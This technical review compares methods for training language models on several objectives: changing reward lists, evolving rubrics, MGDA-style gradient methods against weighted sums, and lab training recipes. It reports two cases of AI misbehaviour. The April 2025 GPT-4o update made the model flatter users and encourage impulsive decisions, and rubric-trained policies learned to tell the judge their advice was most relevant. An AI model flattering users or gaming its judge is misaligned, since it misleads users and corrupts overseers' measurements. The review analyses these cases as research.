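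When training on a weighted sum of losses has converged, $\sum_i w_i g_i = 0$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of loss $i$. If objective $k$ is then removed, the remaining weighted gradients add up to $-w_k g_k$. The next gradient descent step therefore moves along $+w_k g_k$, the direction in which loss $k$ rises fastest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes describes what can happen if optimisation continues without the removed objective.

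If every response already satisfies an objective, removing it from a weighted sum doesn't change the next update. But if later updates start to erode the behaviour, no reward remains to restore it.

### Research on changing lists

Dynamic multi-objective optimisation is a branch of evolutionary computation that deals with problems that change while the search is running. Most of this work concerns objectives whose formulas change over time. *Dynamic Multi-Objectives Optimization with a Changing Number of Objectives* (Chen, Li and Yao, 2016) covers problems where objectives are added or removed. For example, energy consumption becomes an objective when someone unplugs a computer.

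Their first theorem states that every Pareto optimal solution remains optimal when an objective is added, and that the Pareto set can only shrink when one is removed. Suppose $x$ is optimal on the old objectives and $y$ dominates it after a new one is added. Then $y$ is no worse than $x$ on any old objective, and it cannot be better on one without dominating $x$ on the old list. So $y$ must tie with $x$ on every old objective and be better on the new one.

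The theorem's statement therefore omits an exception for exact ties. The point (0, 0) above is an example, since (0, 5) ties with it on $f_1$ and $f_2$ and beats it on $f_3$. Exact ties are probably rare in language models, but near ties may be common, because a model has billions of parameters and only a handful of objectives. A developer would willingly give up 0.001 points of helpfulness for a large gain on a new objective. The old model may still be Pareto optimal then, but that is little reason to keep it.

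Chen, Li and Yao's algorithm maintains two sets of solutions, one close to the Pareto front and one spread widely. When an objective is added, the algorithm keeps the first set and replaces the second with random solutions. When an objective is removed, it keeps the solutions in the first set that no other dominates, fills the empty places with mutated copies of them, and adds random solutions to the second set. Chen, Li and Yao report good results on problems that grow from three objectives to seven and then shrink to two, using a population of 300.

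*A Scalable Benchmark Test Suite for Dynamic Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks changed the definitions of objectives along with their number. In one of Chen, Li and Yao's problems, the first objective contains a product of $m-1$ variables, so adding an objective changes the first one as well. The new benchmark adds and removes objectives without changing the others. Like the 2016 paper, *An Unbounded Archive-based Transfer Strategy for Dynamic Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) describes a need for more diversity after an objective is added and faster convergence after one is removed.

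These methods are hard to apply to a large language model. The weights of 300 models with 7 billion parameters take 4.2 terabytes at two bytes per number. Low-rank adapters with 34 million parameters would cut this to about 20 gigabytes, so storage alone doesn't rule the methods out. Testing is a bigger problem. If the developer scores each model on 1,000 prompts, one generation requires 300,000 responses, and the 300 generations that Chen, Li and Yao allowed before the first change would require 90 million. Random solutions would not help either, because a language model with random parameters writes gibberish.

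One part of the approach carries over, because a developer who keeps old checkpoints can score them on a new objective. Scoring 20 checkpoints on 1,000 prompts each takes only 20,000 responses, and an early checkpoint may be a better starting point than the latest model. Merging separately trained models is another way to get several solutions without evolving a population.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

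The best-documented case of a changed set of objectives going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update it describes added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user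 feedback can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI normally tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them, and each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own. Separate tests can miss a problem that appears only when the changes are combined, even if the changes don't interact. Suppose the old rewards favour a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.20 points, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.12, so the model stays candid. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04.

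OpenAI's other checks didn't stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals. OpenAI's written guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, but it had no deployment evaluation for it. It has since said it will add one. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to training and system prompts.

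This account is evidence that developers add reward signals to a working mixture and that the result can surprise them. It is weaker evidence about what caused the surprising result, because OpenAI calls its assessment early, says only that the changes "may have played a part", and gives neither the weights on the reward signals nor the results of training without the new signal.

### Revisions to the Model Spec

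OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour, at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists the revisions up to August 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), which summarises the official changelog, describes the last one.

| Revision | What OpenAI changed | Kind of change |
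|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Principles for agents on staying within an agreed scope and limiting side effects | Addition |
| September 2025 | Safe completion in place of the earlier style of refusal | Redefinition |
| October 2025 | Signs of delusion and mania now part of the self-harm guidance | Redefinition |
| October 2025 | A section on respecting users' real-world ties | Addition |
| December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | Addition |
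| August 2026 | A section on capabilities and limits, and no more guidance for pre-reasoning models | Addition and removal |
| October 2026 | Guidance on context and human oversight, and far less on style | Addition and removal |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback, problems found in testing, policy changes and new products as reasons for changing the spec. A survey of more than 1,000 people also led to changes, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025).

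People can disagree about which kind of change a revision makes. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec dropped sections on loving humanity and being curious. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI describing this as deleting style guidance, because loving humanity is not a matter of style. The same revision kept the principle of controlling side effects but lowered its priority, from the highest level of authority to one that users can override.

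OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a statement of the behaviour it wants, usually zero to three months ahead of what its models do, and says that training may lag behind revisions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models do not yet fully reflect the October version. The Spec is not a list of reward functions, so a new section doesn't prove that OpenAI added a reward, but the revisions show that the objectives behind the rewards change several times a year.

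Revisions also complicate comparisons between models. Suppose an old model complies with each of ten sections 90% of the time, and a revision adds two sections on which it complies 50% of the time. The unchanged model's average drops to 83%. OpenAI tests old and new models against the current text. It acknowledges that testing this way explains a small part of the newer models' lead, but argues that the results also reflect real improvement.

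OpenAI is also still working on sycophancy. On the day of the October revision, it updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce overly flattering language for free users, according to the copy of its notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

### Rubrics that change during a run

In some recent methods, the list of objectives changes within a single training run. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A judge model checks a response against each criterion, and the score is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total positive weight. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that a fixed rubric suits only part of a run. If the rubric is too strict for a policy early in training, every response gets a similarly low score and the policy learns little.

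*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) changes rubrics for a different reason. People who write criteria in advance cannot foresee every way a policy might exploit them. Policies have learned, for example, to tell the judge that their advice is the most relevant. At each step, the method samples eight pairs of responses, each with one response from the current policy and one from an earlier version. Another language model looks for differences that the existing criteria don't cover and turns them into about eight new weighted criteria. The method adds these to the human-written rubric for that step only.

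Rezaei and colleagues prove a bound on what missing criteria can do. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric omits some with weights $w_I$, the error in the gradient is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\; \|w_I\|_1.$$

Finding a missing criterion therefore tightens the bound if the criterion belongs to the true reward and has the right weight. The proof does not cover cases where the language model wrongly adds a criterion.

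New criteria also weaken the influence of the old ones, much as OpenAI believes its new signals did. If ten criteria are uncorrelated and have equal weights and variances, the formula that Ichihara and colleagues derived for GRPO gives each a correlation of 0.32 with the advantage. Adding eight more lowers this to 0.24. Still, Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics for a 7-billion-parameter model. Their test rubrics were fixed and contained none of the new criteria, so a policy could not score well on them merely because the training criteria had shifted towards what it already did.

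In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports with citations. Each prompt has permanent criteria based on web searches. At every training step, a language model reads all the sampled responses and adds criteria for strengths that the existing ones overlook or for faults such as copying sources word for word. The software then deletes any added criterion on which all responses score the same and, from the rest, keeps those whose scores have the largest standard deviations.

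Training without the evolving criteria lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened over the run. This is a modest share of the total improvement from reinforcement learning, which raised the final model's average from 53.9 to 65.6. The initial criteria mattered about as much. In a shorter comparison of fixed rubrics, search-based criteria led to an average of 56.7, while a single general rubric for all prompts led to 54.8, about where training had started.

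Selecting criteria by spread can remove those that catch rare but serious mistakes, and these averages may not reveal the problem. If one response in sixteen contains a dangerous mistake, the criterion against that mistake has only about half the standard deviation of a criterion that half the responses meet, so the software would drop it first. The permanent criteria provide some protection, but only against faults that somebody anticipated.

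In *EvoLM* (2026), training updates the scorer between rounds. One model learns both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics that score the answers. After each round of policy training, the method pairs better and worse responses from the policy's own output, then rewards rubrics by how far they score the better response above the worse one. This resembles retraining a reward model on fresh comparisons. The learned rubrics agreed with experts' rubrics on 58.4% of pairs from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 52.5% for rubrics from GPT-4.1. Guessing would give about 50%, so the agreement is weak.

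Rewarding wider margins tends to increase the spread of the scores. If a developer added such a score to a fixed safety reward at a constant weight, safety could lose influence with every round, even though nobody had decided to lower its priority.

Some researchers try to control how the set of objectives changes. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps a record of earlier evaluations, and its instructions warn that drastic changes can destabilise a policy that is learning well. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tests rubric revisions on synthetic pairs of responses before accepting them, though the method relies on a language model that may misjudge work it cannot verify. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that updating the rubrics and the policy together risks feedback loops and drifting criteria.

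A changing rubric also makes the reward curve hard to interpret. A policy that scores 60% on an easy rubric and later 60% on a harder one has improved, but its curve is flat. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not necessarily mean a better score on their benchmarks.

### Is each run still a fixed problem?

The classical theorems still apply to each run in most reward-model training, because the list of objectives is fixed within a run. A developer who changes a reward in May can treat the June run as a new problem without violating the assumptions of the convergence proofs. OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a pre-trained base model. If each update starts there, the new run cannot get stuck at the old optimum as MGDA did in the example.

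The reply doesn't cover methods that change rubrics at every step, or what passes from one run to the next. A developer may reuse weights tuned for one set of reward models with another set whose units differ. Many runs also start from the previous model, so where they end can depend on what that model learned.

Performance on the original objectives can also decline from one run to the next, even if each run succeeds. Suppose the first run produces a model with a loss of 0.3 on each of two objectives and 0.9 on a third that nobody has measured yet. The developer adds the third objective, and the next run produces a model with losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Neither model dominates the other on all three objectives, so both can be Pareto optimal, even though the new model is worse on both of the original objectives.

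A developer can require the new model to score no worse than the old one, within some tolerance, on the objectives used to train both. The old model's scores then constrain the new training run, whereas the theorems treat each run separately. The developer also needs a score for anything that might get worse, and OpenAI's deployment tests in April 2025 had none for sycophancy.

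## Do gradient-combining methods beat a weighted sum on language models?

In theory, gradient-combining methods are at a disadvantage on language models. They need extra backward passes, noise biases their steps, and each step is one that some weighted sum of the rewards would also produce. They could still train better models if the weights they compute during training are good. A fair test compares them with weighted sums tuned with equal care, but such tests are rare.

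### The dispute in multi-task learning

Researchers debated the same question earlier in multi-task learning. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared training on the plain sum of the task losses with MGDA, PCGrad and other specialised methods, on image tasks and simulated robot manipulation. No specialised method consistently beat the sum when it was combined with regularisation that is standard in single-task learning. Kurin and colleagues suggested that the specialised methods act partly as regularisers, which would explain why they had looked better than baselines with little regularisation.

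In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained a series of models on translation and vision tasks, each with different fixed loss weights, and plotted the resulting trade-off curve. The specialised methods did no better than this curve, so a developer could have matched them by choosing suitable weights. Poorly tuned baselines could account for many of the gains in earlier papers.

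The main reply came from Hu and colleagues in 2023, who proved that a weighted sum can miss parts of the Pareto front when the shared layers are narrow. They also reported that specialised methods found balanced solutions on a real dataset that no weighted sum reached. In the same year, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi studied weighted sums across many combinations of tasks and model sizes in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*. They proposed searching for the weights by training a population of models and copying the better ones.

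The multi-task results show that a convincing comparison needs several weightings and equal tuning for every method. They do not settle whether gradient-combining methods beat a weighted sum on language models, where every reward scores the same text.

### GAPO on Mistral-7B

MGDA favours the objective with the shortest gradient, which is often one that has nearly converged. GAPO, from Li and colleagues, is meant to correct this by dividing each gradient by its length ($p = 1$) or its squared length ($p = 2$) before solving MGDA's problem. If both objectives get some weight, each improves at a rate proportional to its gradient's length raised to the power $p$. For gradients of (2, 0) and (−1, 1), MGDA lowers both losses at the same rate. GAPO lowers the first 1.4 times as fast as the second with $p = 1$, and twice as fast with $p = 2$.

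With two objectives and $p = 1$, there is nothing left for MGDA to solve. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ have length 1 and inner product $c$, then

$$\|\lambda u_1 + (1-\lambda) u_2\|^2 = 1 - 2\lambda(1-\lambda)(1-c),$$

which is smallest at $\lambda = \tfrac12$ for any $c$ below 1. GAPO therefore scales the two gradients to the same length and averages them, however much they conflict. This is a weighted sum whose weights are inversely proportional to the gradients' lengths.

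Li and colleagues tested exactly this case. They started from a supervised version of Mistral-7B and trained it with PPO on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested the results on about 8,200 held-out prompts from the same dataset and about 8,550 from HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic:

| Training | Helpfulness, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF | Average, PKU-SafeRLHF | Average, HH-RLHF |
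|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 2.06 | 5.50 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | −1.12 | 2.21 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 2.92 | 5.27 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 3.42 | 6.66 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 6.50 | 10.45 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 6.64 | 9.56 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 7.70 | 11.19 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 7.24 | 11.23 |

GAPO's higher average (7.70 against MGDA's 6.64) comes almost entirely from harmlessness. Li and colleagues scored the policies with the same reward and cost models that supplied the training rewards. They did this for consistency, but the table therefore measures how well each method raised the proxy rewards it was trained on. A policy that had learned to exploit either model would also score well. The HH-RLHF column uses new prompts but the same two models.

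The table has no fixed weighted sum. The closest method is Fast RL, which adjusts the reward weights during training. It came within 0.14 of MGDA on the first dataset and beat it by 0.89 on the second. Safe RLHF did poorly, probably because its threshold only limits the average cost to zero. The starting model already met that limit, so the weight on harmlessness soon fell. A stricter threshold might have changed Safe RLHF's position in the table.

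Li and colleagues test a fixed weighted sum only in a separate comparison with P-GAPO, which multiplies each unit-length gradient by a chosen weight and adds the results. They set the helpfulness weight to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO mostly did better at the two middle settings, and the weighted sum did slightly better at the two extremes. But the same weight has a different effect in each method. If the harmlessness gradient is twice as long as the helpfulness gradient, a helpfulness weight of 0.4 in P-GAPO corresponds to 0.57 in the weighted sum. With only four points on each curve, it is hard to tell whether P-GAPO reaches better trade-offs or just different ones.

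As a more independent check, GPT-4o compared each model's responses with the starting model's, on 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. GAPO with $p = 1$ beat Safe RLHF and came close to the models trained on a single objective. It also did much better than GAPO with $p = 2$, although the reward models had scored the two versions similarly. But a win rate near 50% on 83 prompts has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, so this check can only detect large differences.

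### MGDA-Decoupled

Vári-Kakas and colleagues object that scaling every gradient to the same length treats converged and unconverged objectives alike. Their method, MGDA-Decoupled, divides each gradient by its loss $L_i$ instead, and finds the weights

$$\min_{c} \; \Big\| \sum_i c_i\, \frac{g_i}{L_i} \Big\|^2, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i c_i = 1.$$

MGDA-Decoupled then applies these weights to the original gradients and steps against $\sum_i c_i g_i$. An objective gets more weight if its gradient is short relative to its loss. The ratio of loss to gradient length roughly estimates the distance to the objective's minimum, so the method favours objectives that seem farther from their minima. On the two-parameter problem where MGDA stalls, MGDA-Decoupled reached the shared optimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for MGDA on unit-length gradients, 823 for GroupDRO and 1,201 for an equally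 weighted sum.

Using one set of vectors to choose the weights and another to take the step gives up MGDA's guarantee. Take gradients of (2, 0) and (−1, 1) again, with losses of 2 and 1. Dividing by the losses gives (1, 0) and (−1, 1), whose shortest weighted average has weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The update is then

$$0.6\,(2, 0) + 0.4\,(-1, 1) = (0.8, 0.4),$$

and its inner product with the second gradient is −0.4. The second loss therefore rises, although Vári-Kakas and colleagues say that they designed the method to improve every objective at once.

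The optimiser can have the same effect on ordinary MGDA. Vári-Kakas and colleagues used a version of Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each component. MGDA's vector for these two gradients is (0.2, 0.6), which improves both losses equally, but Adam turns it into a step along (1, 1). That step's inner product with the second gradient is zero, as it would be with the plain average. Later steps are less extreme but still don't follow MGDA's direction exactly.

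For the language model experiments, Vári-Kakas and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each prompt and scores for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They built a separate set of preference pairs for each objective and trained two small models with DPO. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers on 15,000 test prompts with the best-scoring response in the dataset. The table gives the net win rate, which is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

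| Method | Gemma-2-2b-it | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| One dataset, ranked by total score | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| Equal weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| GroupDRO | 15.3 | −60.9 |
| MGDA on unit-length gradients | 14.4 | −60.1 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled has the highest score on both models. Vári-Kakas and colleagues report that it gains 2.3 and 4.7 points over the starting models, but it beats equal weights by only 1.2 points on Gemma and 0.7 on Qwen. They tested significance only against the starting model. On Gemma, GroupDRO's gain of 1.5 points over that model was not significant, so the 1.2-point lead over equal weights probably isn't either. The test also resamples prompts, so it does not measure how much scores would vary between training runs.

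MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on individual objectives in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Vári-Kakas and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gets closer to the Pareto front. The consistency is some evidence for that, but the eight comparisons are far from independent, because GPT-4o judged the same models on related qualities.

GAPO is based on MGDA with unit-length gradients. With four objectives, finding the weights is a non-trivial optimisation problem, but the method did no better than equal weights on Qwen and slightly worse on Gemma. Vári-Kakas and colleagues did not include plain MGDA in these tests, so the tests do not show what dividing by the loss contributes. Every DPO loss starts at $\log 2$, so the division matters only once the losses differ.

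The objectives may also have conflicted too little for any method to make much difference. Vári-Kakas and colleagues point out that honesty and truthfulness often agree, that all four datasets draw on the same responses, and that strong regularisation towards the reference model makes the gradients more alike. They expect larger gains for objectives that oppose each other, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

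RACO, another method from 2026, also trains on preference pairs without a reward model. It uses a clipped version of CAGrad that limits the correction for conflicting gradients, and in the reported experiments it gave better trade-offs than earlier methods on summarisation and safety tasks. CAGrad suits developers who have priorities among their objectives, because they can centre its search on the gradient of any weighted sum, not just the plain average.

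### Nine algorithms on the same problems

Lu and Jiang ran the broadest comparison, covering nine algorithms. Five combine the rewards: an equally weighted sum, a smooth version of the Tchebycheff method, a Lagrangian method that maximises accuracy subject to minimum scores on the other objectives, PAMA, and dynamic reward weighting. The other four are MGDA, GradNorm, FAMO and Nash-MTL. Nash-MTL uses a solution from bargaining theory that weights each objective by the inverse of the rate at which the update improves it.

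They trained three models with each algorithm, and with their own method COVER, on the MATH-500 rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They counted interference when an objective fell from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than the noise between steps, while another objective improved after that peak. The 15% threshold is reasonable because runs trained on accuracy alone lost at most 11% of the range, while the runs they checked that used all three rewards lost 23% to 45%.

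Of the 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time:

| Model | Runs with interference, REINFORCE++ | Runs with interference, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, every algorithm except PAMA lowered accuracy from 0.48 to between 0.38 and 0.46 and shortened responses from 530 tokens to between 90 and 340. PAMA hardly changed the model.

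MGDA had the largest drop in accuracy. On the Qwen2.5 base model, it fell 0.42 from its peak, compared with 0.14 for the equally weighted sum. Small steps along the exact MGDA direction could not have caused this, because they never lower any objective to first order. Gradient noise is a plausible cause, because MGDA gives less weight to objectives with noisy gradients. The Tchebycheff and Lagrangian methods had the highest final accuracy on this model, both at 0.44. Neither method compares gradients, and the models trained with them wrote responses three to four times as long as those trained with COVER.

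The strongest evidence for gradient-combining methods comes from Qwen3-1.7B. Under REINFORCE++, accuracy with the equally weighted sum fell 0.20 from its peak as responses shrank to about 210 tokens, while MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO all avoided interference. But dynamic reward weighting and the Tchebycheff and Lagrangian methods did too, so avoiding interference did not require comparing gradients. Under GRPO, even the equally weighted sum avoided it. Each training curve comes from a single run.

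Larger models showed the same dependence on the model family:

| Model | Accuracy earlier in training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.67 (peak) | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.50 (start) | 0.38 |
| Ministral-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 (start) | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-7B, chat | 0.23 (start) | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B, base, on MATH-500 | 0.31 (start) | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, base, on algebra problems | 0.49 (start) | 0.95 |

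Responses shrank to about 100 tokens on the first four models, but on Qwen3-8B they shrank only to about 650, from about 1,900. These runs show that interference isn't limited to small models, but they didn't test MGDA at this size, because Lu and Jiang used only dynamic reward weighting or the equally weighted sum.

On the Qwen2.5 base model, training on accuracy alone also raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.89. Adding the other two rewards raised clarity by only another 0.10 and lowered final accuracy by about a third. Training on clarity alone reduced accuracy even more, to 0.13, which was 0.35 below its peak. The clarity reward checks only for a boxed answer and signs of step-by-step structure, so a wrong solution can earn the full reward. On this task, a developer would probably do better to drop the clarity reward than to look for a cleverer way to combine it with accuracy.

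### A weighted sum with other weights

Equal weights are only one choice. On IFEval, Lu and Jiang also tried other fixed weights, which makes this the closest language model counterpart to Xin and colleagues' design. The scores are averages over three runs, and the three weights apply to helpfulness, constraint following and conciseness in that order:

| Method | Helpfulness | Constraint following | Conciseness |
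|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Fixed 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 |
| Fixed 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| Lagrangian | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

Compared with equal weights, MGDA gives perfect helpfulness and better conciseness but weaker constraint following. A developer who wanted this trade-off would have done better with a weighted sum, because fixed weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 give nearly the same helpfulness and conciseness as MGDA, and constraint following is 0.07 higher.

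MGDA raised constraint following by only about 0.04, compared with 0.19 under equal weights. This fits the problem of silent objectives, because MGDA stops updating the model once every response reaches the 150 words that earn the full helpfulness reward.

GradNorm is the method most likely to have found a trade-off that the fixed weights missed. It combines high helpfulness with constraint following of 0.675, but its conciseness is lower and its scores vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.19. Conciseness is measured against the average length of earlier responses in the same run, so two models with the same score can write answers of very different lengths.

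### COVER

COVER, the method that Lu and Jiang propose, needs no separate gradients. For each objective it tracks a running average $\bar c_i$ of the covariance between the reward and the weight that the policy update gives each response. If this average is below a target $c_i^*$, COVER raises the objective's weight:

$$\log w_i \;\leftarrow\; \log w_i + \eta\,\max(0,\; c_i^* - \bar c_i).$$

The idea comes from the covariance law, under which an objective with a small or negative covariance is about to stall or decline. The rule can raise an objective's weight but never lower it. With the paper's step size of 0.05, a covariance that stays 0.05 below its target raises the weight by 0.25% a step, roughly doubling it in 300 steps.

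In a single run on the Qwen2.5 base model, COVER lost only 0.04 from its peak accuracy, compared with 0.14 for the equally weighted sum. Averages over three runs are less flattering:

| Accuracy target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
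| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

COVER gained nothing at Lu and Jiang's default target of 0.15. It helped at targets of 0.20 and above, which the covariance never reached. At those targets, the rule raised the weight on accuracy at every step, so it worked more like a preset schedule than a controller responding to problems. A fixed weight of 60% or 70% on accuracy might have done as well, but Lu and Jiang didn't test one. Even at the best setting, accuracy was 0.10 lower than with training on accuracy alone.

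On IFEval, Lu and Jiang compared COVER with a weighted sum whose weights were fixed at COVER's averages. COVER scored higher on constraint following (0.714 against 0.676), which they take as evidence that the timing of the weight changes matters. But it scored lower on helpfulness by almost the same amount (0.729 against 0.764), so the result may simply reflect a different trade-off between the two.

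COVER does best when an objective declines slowly. On the MBPP programming problems, it cut the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, though conciseness fell from 0.864 to 0.720. On GSM8K, where accuracy and clarity improved together anyway, every objective finished at most 0.02 below its score with equal weights. On XSum, COVER did not prevent the summaries' coverage from collapsing to 0.05, even though it raised that objective's weight almost fivefold. On Qwen2.5-7B, only a target of 0.10 both reliably reduced the drop and finished above equal weights, so the best target differs between models and a developer has to search for it.

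### How much the comparisons establish

| Comparison | Largest model with a gradient-combining method | Objectives | Fixed weightings tried | Final scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 2 | Four, against P-GAPO only | Training reward models, with a small GPT-4o test |
| Vári-Kakas and colleagues | 2.6 billion | 4 | Equal weights | GPT-4o |
| Lu and Jiang | 1.7 billion | 3 | Equal weights, with three others on IFEval | Training rewards on held-out prompts |

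None of these studies tests every method with a full search over weights and learning rates, several training runs and an independent judge. A program that checks a mathematical answer is close to the true objective even if training used the same program, but a learned reward model can give high scores to outputs that training has made worse. GPT-4o is a more independent judge, although UltraFeedback's scores came from GPT-4, an earlier model from the same company.

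This evidence shows no clear advantage for gradient-combining methods over a tuned weighted sum on language models, but it is too thin to rule one out, especially for large models or many objectives. Plain MGDA looks like a poor choice for reinforcement learning, since it had the largest accuracy drop on MATH-500 and did worse than a fixed weighting on IFEval.

Where gradient-combining methods help, much of the benefit seems to come from rescaling. With two objectives, GAPO only equalises the lengths of the gradients, and it beat plain MGDA on both datasets. Normalising each reward, as GDPO does, can give some of the same benefit without separate gradients and with almost no extra computation. The two approaches are not equivalent, because a gradient's length also depends on how the reward varies with the text.

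DPO with a separate dataset for each objective is a more promising setting. Each preference pair belongs to one objective, so computing separate gradients takes no more backward passes than ordinary training on the same pairs. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that, with four objectives, comparing the gradients and solving for the weights took negligible time. A gain of about one point could be worth so little extra time, if it persists across repeated runs.

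The other case is a long list of objectives that nobody has ranked. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, two objectives have 11 possible weightings and five have 1,001. If text generation takes 80% of an ordinary training step, a run with five separate gradients takes about one and a half times as long as an ordinary run, which is far less time than a search over weights would take. But MGDA doesn't let the developer choose which trade-off it reaches, so a developer who dislikes the result has to go back to choosing weights.

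## How do published training recipes handle several objectives?

In recent technical reports on their open-weight models, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and NVIDIA put more work into keeping objectives apart than into combining their gradients. They give each kind of prompt its own reward, train in stages, or train separate specialist models and then merge them into one. Closed laboratories disclose much less. For example, OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update left out the weights on the reward signals.

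### A reward for each kind of prompt

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single stage of GRPO that covered reasoning, tool use and general alignment. For reasoning and tool-use prompts, the model was trained with a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. For general prompts, a generative reward model (a language model that judges responses in text) scored responses using a separate rubric for each prompt. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar division. Programs and a judge model check answers in mathematics and code, and a judge with rubrics scores helpfulness and safety.

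If a share $p_d$ of the prompts comes from domain $d$, with prompts $D_d$ and reward $r_d$, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \sum_d p_d\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_d}\big[r_d(x,y)\big].$$

Dividing the training data among objectives amounts to a weighted sum whose weights are the shares of the data, though the developers don't describe it this way. It differs from adding several rewards on one response, because a response to a mathematics prompt, for example, has no helpfulness score that could conflict with its mathematics score. Domains interfere only through the shared parameters, much as in multi-task learning. This largely restores the assumption that each objective has its own outputs, and each response needs only one backward pass.

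Rewards within a domain still score the same text. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the development of DeepSeek-R1, quotes DeepSeek as saying that the language-consistency reward slightly lowered performance but made the output more readable. DeepSeek-V3.2's version of GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so a small weight on the length or language reward stays small. DeepSeek also found that domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and that mathematics needs little or none.

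Developers don't have to choose a single compromise between accuracy and length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model trained with three reasoning modes, each with its own length penalty and context window. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA marked some prompts as low-effort and made their reward depend on both correctness and length. The user then decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter answer.

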